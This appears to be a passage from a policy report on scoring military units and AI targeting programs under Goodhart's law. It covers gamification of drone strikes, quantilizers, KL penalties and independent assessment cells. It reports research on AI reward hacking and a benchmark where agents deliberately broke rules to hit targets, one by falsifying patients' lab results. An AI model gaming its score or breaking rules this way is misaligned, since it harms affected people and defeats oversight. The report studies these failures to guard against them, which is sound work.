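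If units do choose what to upload, the archive will make the war look cleaner than it is. Analysts who judged a unit's conduct from its claims would be looking at its best work. Inspectors could correct for this by sampling at random from all drone recordings, including those of flights that earned nothing.

The point values also matter legally. In October 2025, killing a soldier earned 12 points and wounding one earned eight, so a second strike on a wounded man could earn four more. The law forbids that strike if his wounds have put him out of the fight. By mid-2026 the reported rate was 12 points for any casualty. If that now includes the seriously wounded, the ministry has removed the incentive, whether or not it intended to. Capturing a soldier was worth ten times as much as killing him, which gave units a strong reason to accept surrenders. Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) raises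 a broader concern that game-like rewards will dull soldiers to killing, which changing the weights would not fix.

### Keeping units unsure what will count

ePoints tells units in advance what each target is worth. Some economists recommend the opposite. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, the idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict the questions.

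The model has an employer who wants effort on two tasks and a worker who finds one of them easier, but only the worker knows which. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay for each task, some workers will put all their effort into the easier one, and offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem. The employer can instead commit to a coin toss that decides which task earns the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk will then work on both to insure against the result of the toss.

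Suppose the army unit from the earlier example has 100 patrol hours to divide between hunting launchers and guarding the road. It finds hunting slightly easier, so an hour of hunting produces 1.2 points and an hour of guarding produces 1. After the month ends, a coin toss decides which task counts, and the other earns nothing.

| Hours hunting / on the road | Score if hunting counts | Score if the road counts | Average |
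|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 50 / 50 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

A cautious unit accepts five fewer points on average to avoid a month with none, so it guards the road. To get this balance, the government has to compensate the unit for bearing risk it dislikes. Ederer and colleagues prove that random rates do worse than announced ones if the worker isn't cautious enough, if the employer already knows which task he prefers, or if the employer has too little need for balance. Random rates can do better when, for instance, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

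The requirement of caution is a serious problem for software. A program that maximizes its expected score chooses 100 hours of hunting, because that gives an expected score of 60 rather than 55. Training it under thousands of coin tosses would teach it the same choice, since only the average matters over many tosses. Its designers could build in caution with the worst-score rule, scoring each month on the weaker of the two tasks, but that rule balances the effort without a coin toss. This argument extends a theory about employees to programs, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

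### Scoring three indicators out of twelve

A random draw can still reduce the gain from faking a particular number. Suppose the ministry scores three of 12 indicators, drawn by lottery after the month ends. If a unit knew that school enrolment would count, padding the rolls would add 40 points to its score. Each indicator has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, so the expected gain is ten points. A unit that cares about its average score will cheat only if those ten points outweigh the trouble and risk.

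That comparison is with a unit that knows which three indicators will count. Scoring all 12 every month would reduce the gain just as much. If the score is an average, each of the three drawn indicators makes up a third of it. Each indicator has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, so its expected share of the score is a twelfth, the same as when all 12 count. Drawing three helps because inspectors can check three figures properly when they couldn't check 12.

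The calculation also assumes that each trick raises only one indicator. If a single set of doctored drone videos raises four of the 12, on average one of those four will be drawn, and the unit's expected gain from that one trick is back to 40 points.

Cheating may also take money or effort only once. A unit that bribes a head teacher has to pay every month, but software that finds a flaw in the scoring can reuse it with almost no effort. Over a year of monthly draws, a flaw in one indicator would raise the score about three times, for an expected gain of 120 points. That is a quarter of the usual gain, but it is still worth having if the next attempt takes almost no effort, so a lottery deters people better than it deters programs.

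Manheim also considers choosing the measures after seeing the results, which stops units from preparing for them but gives the people who choose an opportunity for abuse. He suggests letting them only drop items from a list fixed beforehand, or leaving the choice to an outsider or a lottery whose rules everyone knows. Random weights match the goal less closely than weights chosen on purpose, and people tend to see them as unfair. For example, a brigade might lose its drones because the lottery skipped its best month.

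### What it costs to keep changing

Changing weights makes scores hard to compare over time. If a tank is worth 40 points, a unit that destroys ten tanks and kills 100 soldiers every month earns 1,000 points when each soldier is worth six points and 1,600 when each is worth 12. Its score rises by 60 percent although its results are the same. Analysts can avoid this by publishing the raw counts and recalculating earlier months with the new weights, much as economists compare output at constant prices.

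New kinds of target are harder to correct for, because nobody collected earlier figures on them. Rotating indicators has the same drawback. If the ministry replaces rocket counts with school enrolment, it should track both for a few months so that analysts can see how they relate. It should also keep the held-out indicators unchanged, because leaders need at least one unbroken series covering the whole campaign.

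Frequent changes also confuse the units. Al-Majdalani points out that a unit may organise itself around the current rules and no longer fit them when they change. Slow deliveries make this worse, because a unit that spent its points on anti-tank munitions may receive them after the ministry has shifted its priorities to infantry. If values change faster than deliveries arrive, units will always receive equipment they chose under the old values. One captain told Shevko that waits of six months were demoralising her troops.

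The worst drawback of routinely changing indicators is political, because it gives a government a ready excuse to drop the one that brings bad news. NATO's command in Afghanistan could have used that excuse when it ended its district ratings. Setting the dates for changes a year ahead helps, because a scheduled change is less suspicious than one that follows a bad quarter. Urgent changes will still be necessary. Ukraine, for example, could hardly have waited for a scheduled review while hundreds of jets got through each week. Al-Majdalani wants any change to the points to be debated as a strategic decision rather than made quietly in the code. At a minimum, the ministry could require written reasons for each change, as it would for dropping an indicator, and record what result would show that the change was a mistake.

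The measures that the cabinet has listed in writing as evidence of failure should not be rotated. If officials could replace the number of residents at home with a more encouraging measure, the terminal objective would no longer bind them.

### Whether a ministry can rotate fast enough

Ukraine raised its infantry values in spring and September 2025, announced the higher reward for drone pilots in April 2026 and changed the weight for jets in December 2026. These changes were five to eight months apart. Human units took time to adjust, so each set of values stayed useful for a while.

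Software may adjust much faster. A planning program that takes the weights as an input has nothing to learn, so it produces a new ranking as soon as someone enters new values. Strange options may rank highly if those values happen to favour them. The speed is useful when the weights are right, but a mistake in them also takes effect the same day.

A system that learns from its scores needs examples, and a war can supply them quickly. Ukraine's units recorded 151,200 hits in March 2026, or almost 4,900 a day. If a system needed 50,000 scored hits to find a flaw in the scoring (an invented number, since the real one would depend on the system and the flaw), it would have enough in about ten days. A system trained on only one brigade's results would take far longer, while one trained in a simulator with a copy of the scoring formula might need no real hits. Ukraine already uses data from the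 scheme to help train AI models, according to its Ministry of Defence, although nothing suggests that it trains them to earn points.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a learning system against a rotating military score, so any estimate of how fast such a system would adapt is a guess. Judging by the arithmetic, a ministry should probably time rotation by the number of scored actions a system has learned from, since calendar time has little bearing on how much it has learned. Bringing back old indicators won't help much, because a system that keeps what it has learned can game them again as soon as they return. The ministry would need new indicators, which people have to design and check.

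For human units, the ministry can set an interval between changes that is longer than the wait for equipment and shorter than the time units need to learn to exploit the score. Ukraine's deliveries took from two weeks to six months. If a learning system can find a flaw in ten days, no interval meets both limits, and the ministry would have to restrict how the system learns from the score or how hard it tries to raise the score.

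## Limiting how hard a system pursues any one indicator

Nearly all the evidence on limiting how hard a system pursues an indicator comes from AI research, so applying it to war is an extrapolation.

### How much selection a flawed indicator can bear

Let M be a plan's score on an indicator, G how far the plan really advances the goal, and e the error, so that M = G + e. In the invented operation, M might be the number of residents a planning program predicts will return under a plan, and G the number who actually would.

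Suppose that G and e are independent, that both follow bell curves (normal distributions) and that the error averages zero. The best estimate of G for a plan that scores m is then

average G + (m − average G) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e))

Var stands for variance, so the fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between plans. The fraction is one half for the district rating described earlier, in which half of the variation was error. A plan with a higher score is still expected to be better, however many plans the program compares. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derived the same formula for language models. In its experiments, however, true quality eventually fell as the score rose, which can't happen under these assumptions.

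One possible reason is that the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors occur much more often than they would under a bell curve. A record score is then more likely to come from an unusually large error than from an unusually good plan.

Suppose each plan would bring home between 0 and 1,000 residents, with every number equally likely. The program scores 999 of every 1,000 plans correctly, but a flaw in the forecast inflates the score of the remaining one by thousands or tens of thousands of residents. The program always picks the plan with the highest score.

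| Plans compared | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Average real returns if flawed plans are otherwise ordinary | Average real returns if flawed plans drive 1,500 residents away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 500 | 498 |
| 10 | 1% | 905 | 885 |
| 100 | 10% | 943 | 753 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 683 | −581 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 500 | −1,500 |

If flawed plans are otherwise ordinary, a wider search helps at first, but once it covers 10,000 plans, the program does no better than picking one at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the same thing happens when values of the goal are evenly spread and an independent error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution.

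The last column is worse because the error depends on the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyses a case in which errors tend to be largest where real merit is lowest. As selection gets stricter, the goal falls to its lowest possible value. The case is mathematical, and nobody knows how many real indicators resemble it. A launcher count might resemble it if the militia parked its launchers among houses, because the strikes that scored highest would also frighten the most families.

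El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give rough limits on how selective a user can safely be. If an indicator has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and its errors are normally distributed, the user can select as few as about the top one in 50 billion. With power-law errors at the same correlation, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, that limit rises to the top 49 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Few military indicators are likely to have even a 0.9 correlation with a political outcome.

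They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how addictive the content was. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Of 100,000 versions of the program, the one that scored best on the measure achieved 986 on the goal, while another would have achieved 56,539. They suspect that feedback makes such failures more likely, because the program changes the user whose reactions it is predicting. Air strikes also change the enemy and the population, so a targeting program that did well on last year's data could still fail this way.

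### Whether anyone can find the turning point in advance

Planners in the example could stop at about 100 plans if they knew how common the flaw was. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't know this because nobody can write the true goal as a formula. Without one, developers can't measure how the error behaves at its extremes or find the breaking point beforehand. The paper concludes that they must set a limit in advance, by stopping optimization early or restricting a model's capacity. Its concern is people losing control of general-purpose AI, but the reasoning would also apply to a targeting program.

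*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that developers can find a safe stopping point without knowing the true goal, as long as they can put an upper limit on how far it might differ from the proxy. The proof treats the proxy and the goal as directions separated by an angle. Developers track how much the proxy score rises for each unit of change in the system's behaviour, and stop when this rate falls below the steepest possible rate multiplied by the sine of the largest plausible angle. They would stop at half the steepest rate for an angle of 30 degrees, and at about 17 percent of it for 10 degrees. Up to that point, the system cannot have become worse at any goal within the angle. The proof assumes that gains shrink steadily as optimization continues, and someone still has to choose the angle, which in a war means judging how badly the indicator might misrepresent the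 political objective.

Developers can also learn from experience how hard to let a system pursue an indicator, if they can measure the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted a curve to tests that picked the best of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This worked because the experimenters had a model whose scores they treated as the truth. The nearest equivalent in the invented operation is the survey of residents, which arrives monthly and has a margin of error.

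Maier and colleagues also make the less certain claim that serious harm is a plausible default under continued optimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined two reward models and found that the models' scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that their errors are too. They warn that future sources of reward may be different.

A limit is still justified despite these objections, but the argument for it doesn't establish where the limit should be. If planners can't locate the turning point, they can't be sure that their limit comes before it. They would do best to start with a limit within the range that past operations covered, and loosen it only while the held-out survey results keep improving.

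### Caps and "good enough" thresholds

The simplest limit is a cap, a score above which a plan earns no further credit. In the example, a cap of 1,000 would be useless because only flawed plans could reach it. With a cap of 900, about one honest plan in ten ties with the flawed ones. If the program breaks ties at random, it picks a flawed plan only about 1 percent of the time, even after comparing 10,000 plans. Average returns are about 946 if flawed plans are otherwise ordinary and 926 if they drive people away, which is better than any row in the table.

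Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents the worst failures from heavy-tailed error. But the cap has to apply to each plan's score, not to the average, because a program could average 900 over 30 plans with 29 ordinary ones that score 500 and one with a claimed score of 12,500.

A "good enough" threshold lets the program stop at the first plan that passes. At a threshold of 900, this gives the same odds as the cap and takes much less computing. The threshold must stay modest, since no honest plan in the example could reach 1,001. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, raising the threshold eventually makes the passing plans no better, on average, than plans picked at random.

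A threshold alone also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the system chooses. A program that always picks the highest-scoring plan meets any threshold that can be met, so the designers also have to specify the random choice among acceptable plans.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this idea into a design with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the plans experienced officers would draw up, weighted by how likely they are to propose each one. It ranks these plans by score, keeps a fixed top share, and picks one at random.

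Suppose one in 10,000 of the officers' plans would end in disaster, and nobody knows how to recognise it. The top 1 percent of 10,000 plans is 100 plans. At worst, the disastrous plan is among them, and a random draw picks it one time in 100. A program that always took the top-scoring plan would pick it every time it ranked first. In general, a quantilizer that keeps a share q of the plans chooses any given plan at most 1/q times as often as the officers would, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs.

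This protection reduces performance somewhat. If plans' scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 percent average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 plans averages about 3.9.

Repetition is a bigger problem, and MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the program draws a new plan every day, a daily risk of one in 100 becomes an 84 percent chance of at least one disaster over the 180 days before the terminal objective lapses. The risk would have been about 2 percent over the same period if officers had chosen the plans themselves. To keep the worst-case risk over the whole period to about 10 percent, the program would have to draw from the top 18 percent of plans each day. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent. That is doubtful in a war, because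 decoys that fool the program one day will probably fool it again the next.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. It holds if there is a limit to how far a plan's true value can exceed its score. If the benefits the score misses can be arbitrarily large, ordinary plans may work well because of benefits that the top-scoring plans lack. For example, officers might routinely warn a village before a strike, which earns no points, and the highest-scoring plans might skip the warning.

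Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a jumping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a system trained only on the score leaned until it fell over. In another, a pinball program trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points forever. Quantilizers did better than full optimization on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only on the robot task, when they copied the top 1 percent of demonstrations, and did slightly worse than imitation on the other two. These results support using quantilizers to protect against a bad score, but not to reliably improve on what people already do.

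A quantilizer is also only as safe as its base distribution. The plans of Ewell's division in the Mekong Delta already used too much firepower, and a quantilizer built on them would have favoured the ones with the highest body counts.

### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

AI developers more often penalize a model for departing from its earlier behavior. They start with a model they trust and train it to raise its score minus this penalty. The penalty usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's actions have changed.

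In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the experimenters measured what happened as language models moved away from their starting point. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the distance, and fitted two curves to true quality:

- picking the best of n answers: d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its score: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differed between the two methods, and b depended on the size of the scoring model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, quality peaks exactly halfway to the distance at which all the gain is lost. The KL penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would, and didn't raise the true quality a model reached at a given distance.

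Kwa and colleagues later showed how the penalty can fail completely. Suppose a trusted model would propose a particular plan once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a thousand. The KL divergence is then about 0.006, compared with about 3.6 for picking the best of 100 plans. If the forecast overstates that plan's value by a million points, the average score rises by about 1,000. With heavy-tailed error, a model can therefore get an enormous score with almost no penalty while doing no more good than before.

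If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, a penalty allows real improvement. Kwa and colleagues looked for extreme errors in one reward model by searching for text that would fool it. A model that produced their best example 1 percent of the time would have raised its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. There is less reason to expect light-tailed errors in a hand-written military score, because misreading one field of decoys could add hundreds of launchers to the count.

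In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as an indicator that correlates with the true goal in the situations a trusted policy encounters, and reward hacking as optimizing that proxy with a worse result than the trusted policy achieved. They penalize a system for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for taking unfamiliar actions. For example, a targeting program could issue routine-looking orders that moved its strikes a little closer to a town every night. A penalty on unusual orders might miss this, but a penalty on unusual situations would grow as the strikes approached the town.

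The change improved true performance in all four tests, which covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model. The usual penalty was hard to tune in some of them.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and planned for the worst goal that would still fit the known correlation. They prove that the real improvement over the trusted policy is at least

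rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here r is the correlation, P is the improvement in the proxy, and D measures how far the mix of situations and actions has moved from the trusted policy's. Improvements are in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy improvement of 1, the goal improves by at least 0.38 if D is 1.5. If D is 5, the lower limit falls to −0.4, so the result could be worse than the trusted policy's. If the system enters situations that the trusted policy never reached, there is no lower limit.

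In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case results than the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. Both methods depend on the correlation between the indicator and the objective in familiar conditions, and an enemy can change those conditions. If the militia began building decoys, a correlation of 0.8 from last year's fighting might fall to 0.3, and a program still set for 0.8 would pursue the indicator too hard.

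### AI agents under pressure to hit a target

Instructions are the easiest way to limit an AI agent, but they aren't reliable. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark included the agent that overwrote patients' lab results, gave agents two versions of each task, with identical rules and tools. The prompt required the agent to reach the target in one version and only described the target as desirable in the other. The table gives the share of runs with deliberate violations.

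| Model | Target desirable | Target required | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 27.5% | 30.0% | 28.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.5% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 35.9% |
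| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 42.5% | 45.0% | 43.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.0% | 42.5% | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% | 62.8% |

Across all pairs of runs, agents broke the rules only slightly less often when the target was desirable (29 percent of cases) than when it was required (34 percent). Three models broke them more often with the softer wording. A commander who tells an agent that a target of 50 launchers is desirable rather than required should expect only slightly better behaviour.

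When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations condemned at least 82 percent of them. Since most of these models could already identify their violations, repeating the rule in the instructions may not help much.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed none of the 40 test scenarios, but its true failure rate on such scenarios could still be almost 9 percent. The next version of a model may also do worse. The failure rate rose from 40 percent in Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent in Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 percent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent in GPT-5.5.

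Li and colleagues recommend training agents to treat rules as limits on which strategies are available, not as penalties to weigh against the task. Designers of a military agent can also put the limit outside its control. The agent in the clinical trial could falsify lab results because it had permission to edit the patient files. A separate program could count a military agent's nominations and reject any above the ceiling. The agent should have no access to that program or to the records of what its strikes hit.

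### Limits on a targeting program

The most obvious military cap is a ceiling on nominations per day. Officers who have four hours a day and need 20 minutes to check each target can check 12, so the program should send no more than 12. This protects the time for checking but doesn't reduce how hard the program searches. A program that scores 10,000 possible targets and forwards 100 is selecting the top 1 percent. If the ministry lowers the ceiling to ten, the program selects the top 0.1 percent, where extreme errors are more common. The ministry should therefore also limit how many options the program scores, or have it draw the 12 at random from a larger group of good targets that lawyers and officers have already approved.

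Under a casualty threshold, strikes expected to kill more civilians need a more senior person's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that they asked more than 50 times and that he approved every request. The rule may still have discouraged commanders from proposing other strikes. A program could stay under the threshold by splitting one strike into several smaller ones, so the threshold should apply to total expected deaths in an area over a day or a week.

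The third control closes the target list when another target would add little. In the invented operation, planners could rank launchers by how many rockets a month each strike is expected to prevent, and close the list once the next ten strikes would prevent less than half as many as the first ten. This is based on the stopping rule for an angle of 30 degrees, although a war wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly.

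Suppose each rocket prevented brings 20 residents home, while the noise and damage from every ten strikes keep 300 away. The planners don't know either figure.

| Targets struck | Rockets prevented by the last ten | Change in residents from the last ten | Total change in residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | +500 | +500 |
| 20 | 26 | +220 | +720 |
| 30 | 18 | +60 | +780 |
| 40 | 9 | −120 | +660 |
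| 50 | 4 | −220 | +440 |

The ten targets after the first 20 would prevent 18 rockets, less than half of 40, so the rule closes the list at 20. The best stopping point is 30, so closing at 20 gives up 60 returns. Striking all 50 would give up 340, even though every batch prevents some rockets and the launcher count keeps rising. With different numbers the rule could close the list much too early, so the cabinet should compare the rule with the survey when it reviews the strategy.

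The commander can still ask to reopen a closed list, but has to explain what the extra strikes would achieve. This reverses the usual pressure on staff to justify leaving a known target alone.

### If the enemy sets no limits

A commander may object that an enemy who optimizes without limits will find better plans and carry them out faster. This is true if the indicator is accurate. If the merit of plans follows a bell curve and the indicator measures it without error, the best of 10,000 plans will average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 will average 2.5, so a force that restricts itself to 100 plans gives up a real advantage.

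The objection is strongest in air and missile defence. An incoming missile either gets through or doesn't, the result is known within minutes, and stopping it is nearly the whole purpose of the system. A daily ceiling on interceptions would let missiles through for no good reason. A ministry should let these systems work as fast as they can, while still preventing them from firing at airliners and friendly aircraft.

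It is weaker for offensive campaigns meant to change what people do, where errors are larger and results take months to appear. In the earlier example with one flawed plan in 1,000, an enemy that compares 10,000 plans does worse than a force that compares 100. The enemy may win more of the daily exchanges by its own count and still be further from its political aim. Its attacks still endanger troops, though, so a government may have to accept a higher limit when its own forces are in immediate danger.

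Hard optimization also gives an opponent something to exploit. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries have reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a proxy, so a program can look safe in trials and fail in use. If the militia learns which features produce the highest score, it can build one decoy that a maximizing program will always strike first. A program that picks at random from 100 high-scoring targets, including the decoy, would choose the decoy only one time in 100.

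An adversary can exploit limits too. If the militia discovers that the program nominates at most 12 launchers a day, it can bring out 40 at once. The cabinet can keep the limit secret and approve a higher one in advance for emergencies. The higher limit would take effect when rocket fire on the district passes a set level, and would expire after two days. Rocket fire is a better trigger than the number of launchers detected, because the militia could raise that number with decoys.

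## Setting up an independent assessment cell

Caps, closing rules and renewal votes only work if someone compares the force's numbers with what is happening to the people the operation is meant to help. An assessment cell makes this comparison to judge whether the operation is achieving its objective. Commanders usually keep the cell on their own staff. A government that wants a more independent one has to decide whom it reports to, where it gets its data, how hard it is to dismiss, what it may publish, and whether it can retire an indicator.

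In the invented operation, the statistics office already surveys the displaced residents. The cell could have about 20 people, mostly survey statisticians from that office and specialists on the region. It would also need an engineer who can read the ranking program's logs and a few officers who can explain how strikes work. Afterwards, those officers should return to posts the commander doesn't control.

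### Crew reports and photographs in 1941

Early in the Second World War, Britain's Bomber Command relied heavily on its crews' accounts of what they had hit at night. These accounts were encouraging, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had his assistant David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist, check them against photographs from more than 100 raids in June and July 1941. The photographs covered 48 targets and over 500 sorties, according to War History Online.

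Only one in three of the aircraft whose crews had recorded an attack on the target had come within five miles of it, an area of nearly 80 square miles. The share was two in three over the French ports but one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre. Under a new moon it was one in fifteen.

Butt did not work for the air force, and his superior could take the result straight to the prime minister. The photographs belonged to the air force, but Butt could examine them himself instead of relying on a summary. A modern cell likewise needs access to the raw drone recordings and the software's logs.

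Senior air officers disputed the findings, but Churchill told the chief of the air staff to give them urgent attention. The air force worked on navigation, and in February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to aim at the built-up areas of German cities, which crews could find more easily. Butt had shown that the bombs were missing but had not asked whether hitting a city would help win the war, and War on the Rocks points out that nobody quite knew what damaging German morale meant. A cell that checks only accuracy may prompt a force to pick targets it can hit, so the cell should judge results against the terminal objective.

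Collecting separate data costs money, duplicates some of the command's work and can endanger interviewers. The cell's data may be worse than the command's, which come from many more sensors. As a reasonable compromise, the cell can collect the held-out indicators itself and have direct access to the command's raw records for everything else.

### Whom the cell reports to

A cell on the commander's staff hears about plans early and can get a question answered the same morning. It can also persuade the commander to change course without embarrassing him. But he controls the careers of the people judging his campaign.

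Moving the assessors to another agency doesn't make them independent if they still have to agree on one figure with the command. In 1967 the CIA and MACV, the American command in Vietnam, had to settle on a joint estimate of enemy strength. MACV put it at about 299,000, while CIA analysts, most persistently Samuel Adams, argued from captured documents that it was closer to 500,000. Much of the gap came from part-time village militia, about 120,000 people by one count. MACV wanted to leave them out because many were old people or teenagers with few weapons. The analysts replied that the militia laid many of the mines and booby traps that killed American soldiers.

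In August General Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, cabled Washington that counting the militia would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000. He warned that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion after the command had projected an image of success for months. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, wanted an agreed estimate, and in September his representative largely accepted MACV's terms. The final version, completed in November, eleven weeks before the Tet Offensive began, put the military force at 223,000 to 248,000, listed political organisers separately and gave no current figure for the militia.

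Part of this was an honest disagreement about definitions, like the one over which Russian casualties count towards Ukraine's target. In 1982 the broadcaster CBS accused Westmoreland of a conspiracy to hide the enemy's strength. He sued, then dropped the case in 1985 before the jury decided. Still, Abrams's cable shows that the command cared how the total would look. The agreed figures also gave readers little idea of how far apart the two sides' estimates had been. A cell should therefore be free to send political leaders its own number alongside the command's, with an explanation of the difference.

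Analysts at US Central Command (CENTCOM) made a similar complaint in 2015, alleging that their superiors had altered or held back intelligence to make the campaign against Islamic State look more successful. The DoD Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes 152 sworn interviews with 120 witnesses and searches of 17 million files and 2 million emails. Investigators also checked every edit between the first and final versions of a random sample of 140 intelligence products, to see whether the changes tended to make Islamic State look weaker or Iraqi forces stronger.

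The investigators did not substantiate the charges. They found no false facts or analysis, no intent to distort, no systematic distortion and no misconduct, but they understood why many analysts suspected distortion. Half of the analysts surveyed believed that CENTCOM had distorted intelligence, according to The Washington Times (2017). Some officials at other agencies said that CENTCOM's products were more positive about Iraqi forces than their own. The command sometimes left out reports that operators on the ground had not confirmed, and some analysts censored themselves because they thought they knew what their leaders wanted.

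The sample of edits does not capture self-censorship, because if an analyst softens a judgement before writing the first draft, nobody has to edit it later.

In 2016, a Joint Task Force of House Republicans had been more critical. It found CENTCOM's assessments overly optimistic and suggested that officials had relied too much on commanders' reports from the field, according to CNN (2017). Both inquiries could be partly right, because assessments can lean towards optimism without anyone intending it.

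The Defense Intelligence Agency employed many of the analysts, but they worked for CENTCOM's intelligence director. The inspector general recommended putting in writing who set the analysts' standards and priorities. He published his findings 20 months after the first complaint, too late to help anyone who had relied on the disputed assessments during the campaign.

In the invented operation, the cell could report to the cabinet and send the same text to a legislative committee, because ministers, like commanders, prefer good news. It would also file its own estimate before seeing the command's, so that neither the commander's view nor a guess at it could influence the first draft.

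### Protection from dismissal

Assessors who can lose their jobs for reporting poor results have a reason to overstate progress. A fixed term protects the head of a cell, but recent American experience suggests that the staff and budget also need protection.

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, Military Times (2025) reported. He said a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Former senior officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get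 weapons into the field faster but risked the loss of independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorized civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO gives several reasons for this drop, including that some processes had become simpler, and that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Troops could therefore receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems,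 watchdog warns* (2026).

The gap is widest in the fastest-moving programs. Military Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 efforts on a streamlined acquisition path, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this oversight.

The Pentagon's work on civilian harm is closer to what an assessment cell does, and it shrank even further. In 2022 the department adopted a 133-action plan to reduce and respond to civilian harm. The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and part of the other four. Officials then proposed large cuts, and as of April 2026 Hegseth had not announced a decision on them. But the Army had already stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to open in October 2025, and the steering committee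 had stopped meeting. The plan's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires, went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

The loss of the database soon mattered. In May 2026, during the war with Iran, the top American commander said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. An earlier article in The Intercept (2026) pointed out that such a database could have helped. (A later section covers the strike on a school in Minab.)

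Congress had not repealed the law behind either office. A legislature that wants an assessment cell to last should therefore write a minimum staff, a budget and a list of duties into the law, along with the cell's existence. A government may still ignore that law. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving that notice.

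There are also good arguments against making a cell hard to remove. Voters elect governments partly to reorganise the bureaucracy, and a protected office can become slow or be wrong. The civilian-harm program was slow before anyone proposed cutting it. Its steering committee took until December 2024, more than two years into the plan, to assign offices responsibility for the plan's actions. Limiting the cell's head to a single five-year term would give the government a regular chance to choose someone better. During the term, the government could remove the head only by sending written reasons to the legislature.

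### The case for speed

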